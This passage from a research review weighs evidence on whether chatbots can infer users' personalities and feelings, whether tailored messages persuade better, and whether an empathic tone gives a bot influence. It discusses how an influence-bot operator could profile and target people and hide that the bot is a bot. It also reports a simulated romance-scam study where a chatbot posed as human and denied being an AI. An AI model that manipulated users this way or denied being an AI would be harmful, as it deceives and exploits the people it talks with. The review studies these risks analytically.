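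*Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable recent result. Seven commercial models scored people's personalities from recorded streams of thought or daily video diaries, in which they talked freely about themselves. The scores' agreement with the speakers' self-ratings matched or exceeded established benchmarks, such as how well people's self-ratings agree with ratings by those who know them. The average of all seven models agreed best, and the scores also predicted daily behaviour and mental health outcomes. The University of Michigan's press release, *Say what’s on your mind, and AI can tell*, says that AI can judge people as accurately as those closest to them, or even more so, but later notes that the study, which had just over 160 people, didn't test the AI against friends or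 family.

No single personality trait is consistently the easiest to infer. Matšenas and colleagues did best on extraversion and Zhu and colleagues on conscientiousness, while the top entry in the 2024 competition described in the previous section did best on emotional stability. Accuracy may depend more on the kind of conversation than on the trait.

### Stated feelings and hidden ones

People often tell a chatbot how they feel. In the ChatGPT histories, mood and mental state made up 11.6% of the messages with personal information, behind only work and study (25.1%) and habits (18.7%). A model doesn't have to infer the emotion in a message like one donor's "the fear is freezing me".

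Models also do well on tests that describe a situation and ask how the people in it feel. *Heartificial Intelligence* (Williams and Rosman, 2025) found that large language models consistently beat humans, including psychology students, on standard tests of understanding other people's thoughts and emotions. But test writers decide on the right answer and put clues to it in the text, which people writing about their own lives have no reason to do.

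In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 123 people uploaded 729 of their own social media posts and labelled each post's emotions from a list of 28 options. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and other people labelled the same posts. Against the writers' own labels, the models' average F1 was 0.40, compared with 0.32 for human readers who shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and 0.28 for readers who differed on at least two of these. The models found about half of the emotions the writers had chosen, but more than half of the models' labels did not match the writers'.

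Even these figures probably overstate how well the models detect hidden feelings, because Li and colleagues asked the writers which emotions the post expressed. A person who was miserable but posted a cheerful holiday photo could correctly choose "joy". The models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may detect subtle cues better, but no model can detect a feeling that left no trace in the text. Giving the models the writer's demographics improved their labels slightly, so a profile might slightly help a bot infer someone's mood.

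### What a confident wrong profile does

A system that remembers its users can store a guess as though it were a fact. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, used Llama 3.3 70B to write user profiles from chatbot conversations and paid people to judge whether each entry was justified. Entries based on real conversations had problems considerably more often than entries based on conversations generated for testing. GPT-5.4 then sorted the 1,225 entries the judges were unsure about. It classified 54% as cases where Llama had generalised too far, for example by turning one translation request into "is learning French". In another 16%, Llama had attributed details of the task to the user, so a profile could list five years of marketing experience taken from a fictional cover letter.

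For an influence campaign, an error like this mostly means a wasted message, but it may do more harm to the person it describes. Zaman and Garimella worry that advertising systems could use such guesses to decide who sees offers of jobs, housing or credit, though they didn't measure whether this happens. If it does, a female engineer whose profile lists her as a man might miss an offer meant for women in technology, and she couldn't correct an entry she doesn't know exists. Correct guesses are also a problem, because they reveal something the person may have chosen not to mention.

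An operator who wanted to catch the errors would find most of the obvious checks unreliable:

- **Running the same model again.** Zhu and colleagues found that a model gave nearly the same personality scores each time, even though the scores had little to do with people's own answers.
- **Comparing several models.** In that study, the models agreed with each other far better than any of them agreed with the people. Averaging did help in the study by Wright and colleagues, so models don't share all their errors.
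- **Asking the model how sure it is.** Matšenas and colleagues cite a study of ChatGPT-4 by Piastra and Catellani in which the model's confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy.
- **Showing people their profiles.** Participants in the guided conversations rated the AI's profile 4 out of 5 for accuracy on average, the same as the questionnaire's, although the two often disagreed.

The method can still be useful to a manipulator even if it profiles individuals wrongly. In *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026), researchers at ETH Zurich call the risk to any one person quite small but see "major risks at large scale", such as propaganda campaigns.

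### What an empathy dataset still adds

A decision to release a dataset should depend on its marginal risk, the harm that the release makes possible beyond what people could do without it. For trait inference, general models have made this risk small. Without training on Empathic Conversations, GPT-4 predicted state empathy almost as well as models fine-tuned on it. Matšenas and colleagues cite correlations of 0.29 to 0.33 for GPT models that scored personality from Facebook posts without special training, somewhat lower than those of the Facebook-trained model in the previous section. Training on Facebook data helped, but it took more than 66,000 participants.

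The benefit of a smaller labelled dataset is less clear for personality. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* reports that, on a large set of written answers, models agreed more closely with people's self-reports the more researchers customised them, and zero-shot models did worst. Wright and colleagues, however, found that zero-shot models matched or beat purpose-built ones. The type of text may explain the difference.

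Labels are useful for testing. An operator who has only a general-purpose model gets a complete, fluent profile of everyone, but can't tell whether the correlation between inferred and true scores is closer to 0.44 or 0.12. With a few hundred people whose true scores are known, the operator can measure this and drop the traits the model infers poorly.

Labeled data also makes small, cheap models possible. In the ETH Zurich study, *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa on 62,090 ChatGPT conversations from 668 people. The models sorted people into three levels on each trait and beat random guessing in several cases, with up to 61% accuracy according to Desmarais. In the study of chatbot profiles, Zhang and colleagues trained RoBERTa on their human judgments to detect unjustified entries.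 It reached an F1 of 0.726, compared with 0.634 for the best general model and 0.626 for GPT-5.4. When the researchers sent the flagged entries back for revision in a small trial, the share that people accepted rose from 58% to over 90%. The same step would make a manipulator's profiles more accurate.

But these benefits come from labelled data in general, and Empathic Conversations, with its 75 people, isn't an especially good source of it. Peters and colleagues recruited 600 people through an ordinary online platform for sessions of about 20 minutes, and a company or political campaign could do the same. The dataset's record of both sides of a conversation, with each person's own feelings and their partner's opinion of how empathic they were, would be harder to reproduce. But so far, models have predicted the partner's opinion very poorly.

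## Does knowing someone's traits make a message more persuasive?

Knowing someone's traits makes a message slightly more persuasive at best. In a study of nearly 77,000 people, chatbots with correct information about the person moved political opinions less than half a percentage point further than chatbots without it. Ads that match the reader's personality do a bit better, mainly in how people rate them and less in what they would pay. Almost all of these experiments used self-reported traits, so an operator who has to guess them would lose much of any gain.

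### How matching is meant to work

Personality matching means wording a message to suit the reader's personality. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write ads for the same weekend in Rome, each stressing what its readers would probably enjoy. The ad for extraverts highlighted nightlife and new friends. The ad for people low in conscientiousness encouraged sleeping in and included the line "who cares about schedules and plans?"

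*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) gives two reasons why tailoring a message to someone's traits might make it more persuasive. People may think harder about a message that feels relevant to them, which gives its arguments more chance to persuade. They may also trust a message more if it appeals to a group they belong to, such as a party or a religion. Neither effect guarantees a more persuasive message. For example, someone who thinks harder about a weak argument may notice that it is weak.

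Testing the idea is difficult because a matched ad can beat a mismatched one without being more persuasive than an untargeted ad. Suppose extraverts give the nightlife ad 5 out of 7 and an ad about quiet museums 4. The match may have raised the first score, or the mismatch may have lowered the second. If a plain ad for Rome would also have scored 5, the profile didn't help the advertiser.

A fair test randomly gives people one of three messages, all written with equal care: one tailored to them, one tailored to somebody else, and one not tailored at all. Comparing the correctly tailored message with the untailored one shows how much more persuasive tailoring makes the message. Comparing it with the wrongly tailored one shows whether the profile has to be right, because a message written for a particular person might persuade better just by being livelier. Most of the experiments leave out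 one of the three.

### Experiments where matching helped

The best-known early result is from 2017, before language models could write personalized ads. Matz and colleagues predicted Facebook users' personalities and showed them ads matched to those predictions. According to *Utilizing Social Media Data for Psychoanalysis to Study Human Personality*, this field experiment involved over 3.5 million people, focused on extraversion and openness, and found differences in what people bought. The experiment is unusual in using both predicted traits and real purchases.

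In their 2024 paper, Matz and colleagues reported seven experiments with 1,788 participants, a total that counts 297 people twice. Participants described their own traits in questionnaires, and in most of the experiments they compared or rated ads that ChatGPT or its predecessor GPT-3 had written for different personalities. Extraverts tended to prefer the iPhone ad written for extraverts, and people high in openness tended to prefer the one written for open people, but matching ads to people's agreeableness never worked. Of the 33 effects the researchers tested, 20 were statistically significant.

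Only the last experiment included generic ads. ChatGPT wrote ads for 297 people based on each person's most distinctive trait, and each person rated theirs alongside a generic ad for the same product. The personalised ad for a trip to Rome did better by 0.16 standard deviations (d = 0.16), where 0.2 conventionally counts as small. People also said they would pay $58 more for the trip. For Nike sneakers, d was 0.08, which could easily be chance. Nobody in this experiment saw an ad written for the wrong personality, so it can't show whether the profile had to be right. Matz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say how much of their results comes from good matches and how much from bad ones.

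When 320 people each saw only one ad per topic, they rated ads matched to their traits higher, but matching had no clear effect on how much they would pay for a phone or donate to a politician.

Telling people that a message is tailored to them doesn't seem to make it much less persuasive. Matz and colleagues told some participants that an AI had written the ads for particular personalities, and found no significant change in the effect. A similar finding appears in the title of *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*.

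In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) used a language model to score how much each of ten real political Facebook ads would appeal to people high in openness. Two groups of British participants, 440 and 804 people, then rated the ads from 1 to 5 and answered a questionnaire about their own openness. For each standard deviation of mismatch between reader and ad, the rating fell by 0.07 in one group and 0.08 in the other. They repeated this with ads that AI had rewritten for high or low openness. The drop was 0.03 with ChatGPT; with the older GPT-3 it was 0.01, which was not quite significant. They had no untailored AI version for comparison.

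Matz and colleagues also cite a 2022 meta-analysis of 702 experimental tests of matching messages to people's motivations. It found an average correlation of 0.17 between matching and persuasion, equivalent to a d of about 0.35, which is roughly twice the effect of the Rome ad. But Matz and colleagues point out that researchers still disagree about how matched messages compare with neutral ones, so part of that average may come from mismatched messages doing worse than neutral ones.

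In 2025, Salvi and colleagues published an experiment in which 900 people debated either GPT-4 or another person. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4 with personal information about its opponent had 81.2% higher odds of persuading them than a human without such information. It also gives a success rate of 64.4%, which is the same result expressed as a probability instead of odds of 1.812 to 1. Two equally good debaters would each have a 50% success rate.

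The information consisted of demographic details that participants had supplied and did not cover their personalities. The comparison also changes both the debater and the debater's access to a profile, so GPT-4 might have gained most of that advantage without knowing anything about its opponent. Measuring the profile's effect requires comparing GPT-4 with and without one.

### Experiments where it added little or nothing

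Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, made that comparison, and included wrong profiles too. They had 8,587 Americans report their age, education, politics and other details, then read a 200-word argument by GPT-4 on one of four political issues. A control group read nothing. Compared with that group, support for the argument's position rose by:

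- 6.20 percentage points after an untailored message
- 4.83 points after a correctly tailored message
- 3.12 points after a message tailored to the wrong details

The correctly tailored messages did slightly worse than the untailored ones, but the difference could be chance (p = 0.226). That p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about 3.6 points worse to 0.9 points better, so a large advantage for tailoring is unlikely in this setting. The only clear difference was that incorrectly tailored messages did worse than untailored ones. Giving GPT-4 nine facts about the reader instead of one made no detectable difference.

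Hackenburg and Margetts suggest several explanations. The best argument for a policy may be much the same for everyone. GPT-4 may also represent the beliefs of particular groups poorly, or reduce the groups to stereotypes that put readers off. Readers did notice the tailoring a little, as they were 4.3 points more likely to say that a correctly tailored message would appeal most to someone somewhat similar to themselves, but the tailoring didn't make the message more persuasive.

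Teeny and Matz replied that this result doesn't rule out AI improving personalised persuasion. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agreed and said they had never claimed otherwise. They had tested one model with one way of instructing it, and had suggested that tailoring might help more in a conversation than in a single message.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested conversations on a much larger scale, with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a chatbot that tried to persuade them. In the average condition, the conversation moved them 9.4 points compared with a control group. Personalisation added 0.43 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. The researchers tried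 three methods of personalising, some involving extra training, and none added more than a point.

The chatbots had each person's starting opinion and stated reasons for it, and in some versions nine demographic and political details. Someone's own explanation of their views on immigration should be more useful for persuading them on that topic than their extraversion score. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. By that measure, all the personal information added about as much persuasion as one and a half extra claims.

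The comparison may understate how much knowing someone helps to persuade them, though. A chatbot without a profile also learns about the person from what they say and can respond to it, so a profile adds only what the conversation hasn't revealed.

Experiments by Lin and colleagues on political chatbots show how easy it is to overestimate the effect of personalisation. According to *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), every participant in the first three experiments got personalised answers, and a later analysis identified personalisation as the most effective strategy. The fourth experiment added a group that got answers without personalisation, and *Personalized to Persuade* counts that experiment among the cases where personalisation didn't help.

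*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) tested ads matched to personality. GPT-3.5 wrote one-line phone ads for people high in openness or high in neuroticism. Each of 400 Americans rated one ad, written by either GPT-3.5 or a human, from 1 to 5 and then answered a personality questionnaire. People high in openness gave GPT-3.5's openness ad 4.14 on average, compared with 3.71 from other people. People high in neuroticism rated the neuroticism ad slightly lower than other people did, but the difference was not significant. Meguellati and colleagues suggest that anxious people may avoid a message that plays on their anxieties.

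Even the openness result is weaker than it seems, because it compares different people looking at the same ad. People who are open to new things may like any new phone more, regardless of the wording. The experiment didn't include a generic ad, which could have ruled this out.

The newest results are just as mixed. Caffier and colleagues ran two experiments, with 658 and 642 people, that each compared correct, wrong and no tailoring. Participants saw social media posts for six cancer charities, written by humans or GPT-4.5, and could donate some or all of a ten-cent bonus. The tailoring used participants' self-reported age, gender, politics and religiosity. Wrong tailoring carried a penalty only in the first experiment, and correct tailoring brought a gain only in the second. Participants gave real money, which is a strength, but they had only ten cents at stake.

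Dalmiere and colleagues had 835 Americans read texts on ten political issues. GPT-4 tailored its texts to each person's demographics, politics and a value they had described in their own words. The tailored texts changed opinions no more than a neutral text did (d = -0.01). This shows that a detailed profile doesn't guarantee that a message will persuade, but it doesn't isolate the effect of tailoring because there were no untailored GPT-4 texts.

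*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) doesn't settle whether personalisation makes messages more persuasive either, because only one of its 12 estimates involved personalisation, and that one came from the GPT-4 debates. Overall, it combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found practically no difference between language models and human persuaders (a standardised difference of 0.02).

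| Experiment | People | What the tailoring used (all self-reported) | Correct tailoring compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues, last experiment | 297 | Big Five | A generic ad | d = 0.16 for a trip, 0.08 (not significant) for sneakers |
| Simchon and colleagues | 440 to 804 in each of four studies | Openness | Ads that fit the reader less well | Rating 0.01 to 0.08 points lower per standard deviation of mismatch |
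| Hackenburg and Margetts | 8,587 | Demographics, politics | An untailored message and a wrongly tailored one | 1.4 points worse and 1.7 points better, neither significant |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 76,977 | Opinions, demographics, politics | An untailored conversation | 0.43 points better |
| Meguellati and colleagues | 400 | Openness, neuroticism | Other people's ratings of the same ad | 0.4 to 0.6 points higher for openness, no significant difference for neuroticism |
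| Caffier and colleagues | 658 and 642 | Age, gender, politics, religiosity | An untailored post and a wrongly tailored one | A gain in one experiment, a penalty for wrong tailoring in the other |
| Dalmiere and colleagues | 835 | Demographics, politics, a personal value | A neutral text | d = -0.01 |

The positive results mostly come from studies that asked people how persuasive an ad seemed, and the weak ones mostly from studies that measured whether people's opinions changed. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) also describes the evidence on personalisation as mixed. It treats perceived persuasiveness and opinion change as separate outcomes because what people think of a persuader often doesn't match its effect on them.

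But the experiments that measured ratings also tended to use personality, while those that measured opinions used demographics and political views. *Personalized to Persuade* mentions the argument that personalisation works only with richer psychological information, such as personality traits or moral values. None of these experiments rules that out, because none combines personality profiles, all three kinds of message and a measure of changed opinions in a large sample. So the 2022 warning about predicting personality for persuasion has been tested less well than the one about demographics.

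All the AI-written messages in these tests of tailoring also came from models released by early 2025. Newer models may be better at using a profile, but also at writing untailored arguments.

### What wrong guesses do to the gain

Someone running an influence bot usually can't ask people to fill in a personality questionnaire. They have to infer the traits, and some of the inferences will be wrong.

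Suppose a message that matches the reader gains d over a neutral one, and a message that mismatches loses d. An operator who sorts people correctly with probability p will gain d from a share p of them and lose d from the rest. On average, the gain is

pd − (1 − p)d = (2p − 1)d

At p = 0.5, a coin flip, the gains and losses cancel out. At p = 0.59, the operator keeps 0.18d, or 18% of the gain that perfect knowledge would bring. A p of 0.59 is realistic. By the earlier formula for converting a correlation into a share of people, it corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, a little better than the best whole-trait result from interviews about recent events.

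For the Rome ad, 18% of the d of 0.16 is about 0.03. If the differences in people's ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.16 means about 56 in 100 people rate the matched ad above the generic one, and a d of 0.03 means about 51 in 100 do.

The loss depends on how well the bot can profile people. The chatbot that steered the conversation to assess personality reached a correlation of 0.443, which would preserve about 29% of the gain. The ordinary assistant's correlation of 0.117 would preserve about 7%.

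A mismatched message may also lose more persuasive effect than a matched one gains. If it loses twice as much, the operator has to sort more than two thirds of people correctly to beat the neutral message, so at p = 0.59 the neutral message would do better. Hackenburg and Margetts's results suggest this can happen, since correct tailoring did no better than none, and wrong tailoring clearly did worse.

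An operator could reduce the damage from wrong predictions by tailoring messages only when the prediction is extreme. With a correlation of 0.28, about 70% of the people in the top tenth for predicted extraversion are more extraverted than average. Sending the extravert's message only to this top tenth would keep about 40% of the gain among them, but the other nine tenths of the audience would get the neutral message. All these figures assume, for simplicity, that everyone above average responds equally to the match.

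### Ψ-Bench: inference and persuasion together

*Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested both steps at once, but with simulated people. In each of nearly 700 cases, the language model DeepSeek-v3.2 played a "client" with a written profile that included personality, occupation and speaking style. Another model tried to change the client's opinion in a debate, improve their outlook in a counselling session, or get them to agree to a request such as a lift to the airport. DeepSeek-v3.2 then judged the persuasion on a 9-point scale.

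Han and colleagues tested ten models as persuaders. Giving them the client's true profile raised their persuasion scores by 18.24% on average. With two of the persuaders, the researchers also had a separate model infer the profile during the conversation. Scores rose by 6.4% when DeepSeek-v3.2 inferred it and by 9.1% when a small model trained for the task did. On these numbers, inferred profiles give between a third and a half of the gain from true ones, well above the 18% in the worked example.

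As a control, the researchers gave the persuaders an irrelevant profile, the one in their collection least similar to the client's. The table shows the average persuasion scores and how similar each profile was to the true one.

| Profile given to the persuader | Similarity to the true profile (out of 100) | Score with Qwen3-8B as persuader | Score with DeepSeek-v3.2 as persuader |
|---|---|---|---|
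| None | – | 4.05 | 4.47 |
| Irrelevant | 43 to 48 | 3.74 | 4.56 |
| Inferred by DeepSeek-v3.2 | 49 to 54 | 4.21 | 4.85 |
| Inferred by the trained model | 50 to 53 | 4.26 | 5.05 |
| True | 100 | 4.80 | 5.30 |

Han and colleagues conclude that a profile helps only if it is accurate. The averages support this, since the irrelevant profile brought little or no gain. But by the similarity measure, the inferred profiles were only slightly closer to the truth than profiles chosen for being wrong. Either the measure is too crude to separate accurate profiles from inaccurate ones, or the inferred profiles were not very accurate and helped for some other reason. Han and colleagues suggest that a profile can get some details wrong and still help if it captures what matters for the conversation.

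Results for individual scenarios are less consistent than the averages. In debates with DeepSeek-v3.2 as the persuader, the irrelevant profile raised the score from 4.81 to 5.17, about 40% of the gain from inferred profiles. Perhaps any profile leads the model to focus more on its listener. With everyday requests, the irrelevant profile lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 4.12 to 3.02, so a wrong guess can also hurt performance considerably.

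The simulation probably exaggerates how much a true profile helps a persuader. The client's behaviour is generated from its profile, so a persuader who has read the profile can largely predict the client's responses. No profile of a real person is that informative. The same model also plays the client and judges the result, and it may score arguments higher when they mention the traits it was told to act out.

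Han and colleagues checked the simulation against humans. Five people took part in 50 debates, and simulated versions of them, based on their self-descriptions, debated the same persuader. The average scores were similar, and the human and simulated scores had correlations of 0.45 to 0.50. This suggests that the simulated clients are moderately realistic. It doesn't show that a profile helps to persuade a human, because the researchers didn't compare persuaders with and without profiles in those debates. The 18.24% improvement is in a model's score, not in the number of people persuaded.

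Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles*, used data from real people to study a narrower question, whether a profile of someone helps predict which replies will change their mind. The data came from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that persuade them. (University of Zurich researchers secretly ran persuasive bots on the same forum.) Park and colleagues trained a system to find relevant items in a person's posting history and summarise them as a profile, then had Llama 3.3 70B predict which replies would succeed. The profiles raised its F1 score from 0.33 to 0.47, but its chance of ranking a successful reply above an unsuccessful one rose only from 65% to 68%.

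The choice of information in the profile mattered a lot. With GPT-4o mini as the predictor, profiles made by older methods cut the F1 score from 0.25 to between 0.08 and 0.11. Park and colleagues found that a useful profile depends on the topic, so a fixed list of traits is not enough. For a post about healthcare, it may help to know whether the person puts individual freedom above collective benefit. The researchers predicted which existing replies would persuade someone and didn't test tailored ones, but an operator could use such predictions to choose between drafts.

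### Whether a small gain matters

An influence bot can persuade people without profiling them. The untailored messages in the study by Hackenburg and Margetts moved opinions by about 6 points, and the conversations in the larger British study were even more effective. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a single message, and more than a third of its effect remained a month later.

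The British study found larger gains from techniques other than personalisation. Telling the chatbot to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with just telling it to be persuasive, about five times the effect of personalisation. Using a second model to pick the most persuasive of several replies raised a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of everything they tested would move people 15.9 points. They also estimate that nearly 30% of its factual claims would be inaccurate, which is a more obvious danger than the personalisation.

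Still, a language model can write a different message for each person at almost no extra cost, so even a tiny gain may be worth having. Simchon and colleagues estimate that going from a typical mismatch to a perfect match would persuade another 2,490 people out of every 100,000, and point out that a fraction of a percentage point can decide an election.

That estimate comes from a simulation that uses a rating of 3 out of 5 as the cutoff for being persuaded, but someone can find an ad fairly persuasive without changing their vote. The simulation also assumes perfect matches. The 0.43-point gain in the British study is an average movement on a 100-point scale, so it doesn't mean that 0.43% of people switched sides.

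An average can also hide a large effect on a few people. If personalisation moved 2% of people by 20 points and had no effect on the rest, the average would be 0.4 points, almost exactly what Hackenburg and colleagues found. There is no evidence that this happened, but the average alone can't rule it out. Hackenburg and Margetts found no differences in effect by gender, education, politics or religion, but tailored messages persuaded people aged 46 or over significantly more than they persuaded younger people.

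None of these experiments set out to target people who were grieving, lonely or in debt, and it would be hard to do so ethically. Simchon and colleagues worry about messages that exploit how someone feels at a particular moment, which differs from a lasting trait. A lonely person might respond to a message that would not affect them a month later, and a test of stable personality traits would miss that.

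A profile may also be more useful for choosing whom to approach than for choosing what to tell them. Matz and colleagues cite research linking agreeableness to being easier to persuade, whatever the message. A fraudster could send everyone on a list the same story but start with the people who seem most agreeable. Most tailoring experiments don't measure the benefit of selecting targets this way, because they assign messages at random to whoever signs up.

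## Does sounding empathic give a bot more influence?

Sounding empathic probably helps a bot influence people, and the bot doesn't need to know anything about them first. People rate AI replies as more empathic than most human ones, and in a small experiment simulating a romance scam, an attentive chatbot got more people to install an app than trained humans did. But that chatbot also pretended to be human, and people wrote to it far more often, so the experiment can't show how much its tone contributed.

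Sounding empathic could give a bot influence without the trait-matched messages described in the previous section. For example, the bot could answer every complaint with "That sounds exhausting, and you're handling it well." People who come to trust it may comply with its requests. They may also tell it more about themselves, which would make profiling easier.

### Seeming to care without caring

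In Empathic Conversations, the empathy people felt was only weakly related to the empathy their partners perceived. By the formula used earlier, sorting speakers by their partner's rating into the half who felt more empathy and the half who felt less would be right for 54% of those who opened the conversation and 61% of the others. A count of pronouns was more closely related to perceived empathy than the speaker's own feelings were.

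The partner in a text chat sees only words. If certain words make a speaker seem caring, a language model can learn to produce them from rated examples, whether or not it feels anything like concern. The pronouns are probably just a sign of personal remarks, so adding "I" and "we" to an indifferent message might do nothing. Omitaomu and colleagues also found that the length of what people wrote hardly mattered (a correlation of 0.074), so a bot wouldn't seem more caring just by writing more.

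In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) broke down supportive replies to Reddit posts into ten tactics, such as validating a feeling, paraphrasing the problem and giving advice. Most AI replies followed one formula. They restated the problem and reassured the person that the feeling was normal, sometimes added encouragement, then gave advice or information, followed by more reassurance and advice. The full formula fitted 83% to 90% of AI replies in the first sample and 60% to 83% in a second. Its opening part fitted about 90% of AI replies in the first sample and 61% of human ones.

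Readers still rated the AI replies as more empathic than those written by people with a background in psychology, with averages of 4.14 to 4.20 compared with 3.71. A reply can therefore seem empathic while following much the same steps as replies to other people. This doesn't prove that the formula caused the higher ratings, because AI and human replies differ in other ways too.

In that first sample, none of the AI replies mentioned a similar experience of the writer's own, while 17% of the human replies did. Among well-liked replies from ordinary Reddit users, 68% did. A bot that poses as a person can invent a life story that includes such experiences.

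### Ratings with and without the AI label

It is well established that people prefer AI's empathic writing. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite a review by Ong and colleagues, *AI-Generated Empathy* (2026), in which all 19 effects favoured AI, with an average standardised difference of 0.54. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen AI reply would be rated above a randomly chosen human one about 65% of the time. However, the review also reports that people rate a text as less empathic when they think an AI wrote it. *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (2026) explains that both can be true because the first is a judgment of the reply and the second is a judgment of its source.

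The size of the second effect indicates how much an influence bot gains by hiding that it is a bot. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, varied the true author and the stated author separately. In their first experiment, 641 people rated advice that humans or GPT-4 had written for a friend facing a breakup. Some participants were told that a human had written it, some that an AI had, and the rest were told nothing about the author. The table leaves out the group told nothing and the human advice labelled as AI.

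| Rating from 1 to 5 | Human advice, labelled human | AI advice, labelled human | AI advice, labelled AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall satisfaction | 3.64 | 4.13 | 3.91 |
| Author detects the person's feelings | 3.58 | 4.18 | 3.98 |
| Author seems to have similar feelings or experiences | 3.46 | 3.34 | 3.23 |
| Author wants to engage with empathy | 3.96 | 4.32 | 4.13 |

When advice was correctly labelled as AI or human, the AI advice still scored higher on three of the four ratings. On those three, the AI label lowered the AI advice's score by about 0.2 points, or 0.23 standard deviations. This effect didn't reach the strict significance threshold Festor and colleagues had set, and they call the evidence for it limited. They had also picked the 50 AI texts that earlier readers found most human, so the advice isn't typical of chatbot output.

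Other experiments suggest that the penalty for an AI label is real but small. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024), readers found the same kind of medical advice less empathic under an AI label than under a human one, by 0.27 standard deviations, and less reliable by 0.28. A label that credited both a human and an AI lowered ratings just as much. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), Rubin, Li and colleagues ran nine studies in which 6,282 people described their own emotional situations and got AI replies. When the label named a human author, people found the replies more empathic and supportive and felt better after reading them. The difference came mostly from replies that emphasised sharing the person's feelings and caring about them. People who need comfort may care more about whether a human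 wrote the reply than people who are judging advice to a stranger.

Telling people that an AI wrote a reply doesn't always remove their preference for it. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, ran four experiments with a total of 556 participants. Participants rated AI replies as more compassionate than replies by selected humans, including trained crisis responders, even when they knew who had written each reply.

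Yet people tend to pick a human when given the choice. In three studies in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants imagined painful or happy events and picked a reply from one of two decks, accurately labelled "human" and "AI". They picked the human deck 57% to 62% of the time, but rated the AI replies higher and thought more effort had gone into them.

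The AI's lead was much smaller when the human replies were better. It was more than 0.8 points on a seven-point scale when undergraduate research assistants wrote the human replies, and about 0.2 points when Wenger and colleagues used replies that earlier raters had found highly empathic or that crisis responders had written. The events also differed between these studies, so the better human replies may not explain the whole drop.

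Someone running an influence bot therefore has two reasons to hide that it is a bot. The same words will seem somewhat more caring, and fewer people will avoid the conversation.

### From good ratings to trust and compliance

People who rate a message as empathic won't necessarily act on it. According to Festor and colleagues, people in the medical advice study were also less willing to follow advice that they thought an AI had helped to write. But the experiment changed only the label, not the tone, so it doesn't show whether a more empathic tone would make people more likely to follow the advice. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) cites earlier research in which human-like features in chatbots increased trust, compliance and the disclosure of personal data, though seeming human only partly overlaps with seeming empathic.

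In *I understand your perspective*, Dönmez and Falenska (2025) studied empathic phrases in arguments by having three older language models reply to political posts on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView. Nearly every AI reply expressed trust in the other person, often by starting with "I understand your perspective". Paid readers compared these replies with human comments that had changed the poster's mind, and in 83% of cases they thought the AI reply was more likely to change it.

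But the readers were guessing what would persuade someone else, and the human comments had already changed someone's mind. Expressions of trust were the second rarest of the nine features in those comments, so people evidently change minds without them. This fits the large British study in the previous section, where focusing on facts made chatbots more persuasive.

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of trust and compliance. It studied romance-baiting, a fraud in which scammers spend weeks befriending someone online and then steer them into a fake investment. The researchers told 22 volunteers they would text with two people for seven days. One partner was a trained human and the other was a chatbot built on commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Both followed a plan based on real scammers' playbooks, but kept the friendship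 platonic. On the last day, each tried to get the volunteer to install a harmless app.

The chatbot succeeded with 46% of the volunteers (10 people) and the human partners with 18% (4 people). The volunteers also reported more emotional trust in the chatbot (p = 0.004) and sent it 70% to 80% of all their messages, but they weren't significantly more likely to consider it reliable. One described it as "interested in everything I had to say". Another briefly suspected it was an AI because its answers were so nice and caring, then accepted its denial.

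Several things besides the tone could explain the gap:

- **Effort.** The human partners did this as part of their jobs after six hours of training. They had less practice than a real scammer and less reason to try hard.
- **The request.** The humans recommended a puzzle game and the chatbot a productivity app, which people may simply have found more useful.
- **Chance.** Each volunteer had both partners, so the right test depends on how many installed both apps. An exact test gives a p-value anywhere from 0.03 to 0.18.
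- **Who took part.** The volunteers came mostly from a university community, had to chat for at least 15 minutes a day, and risked no money. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out.

The experiment is good evidence that a chatbot can keep up a trusting friendship for a week while posing as human, but weaker evidence that chatbots outperform human scammers. A better test of tone would have the same bot make the same request to two groups, using a warm tone with one and a neutral tone with the other.

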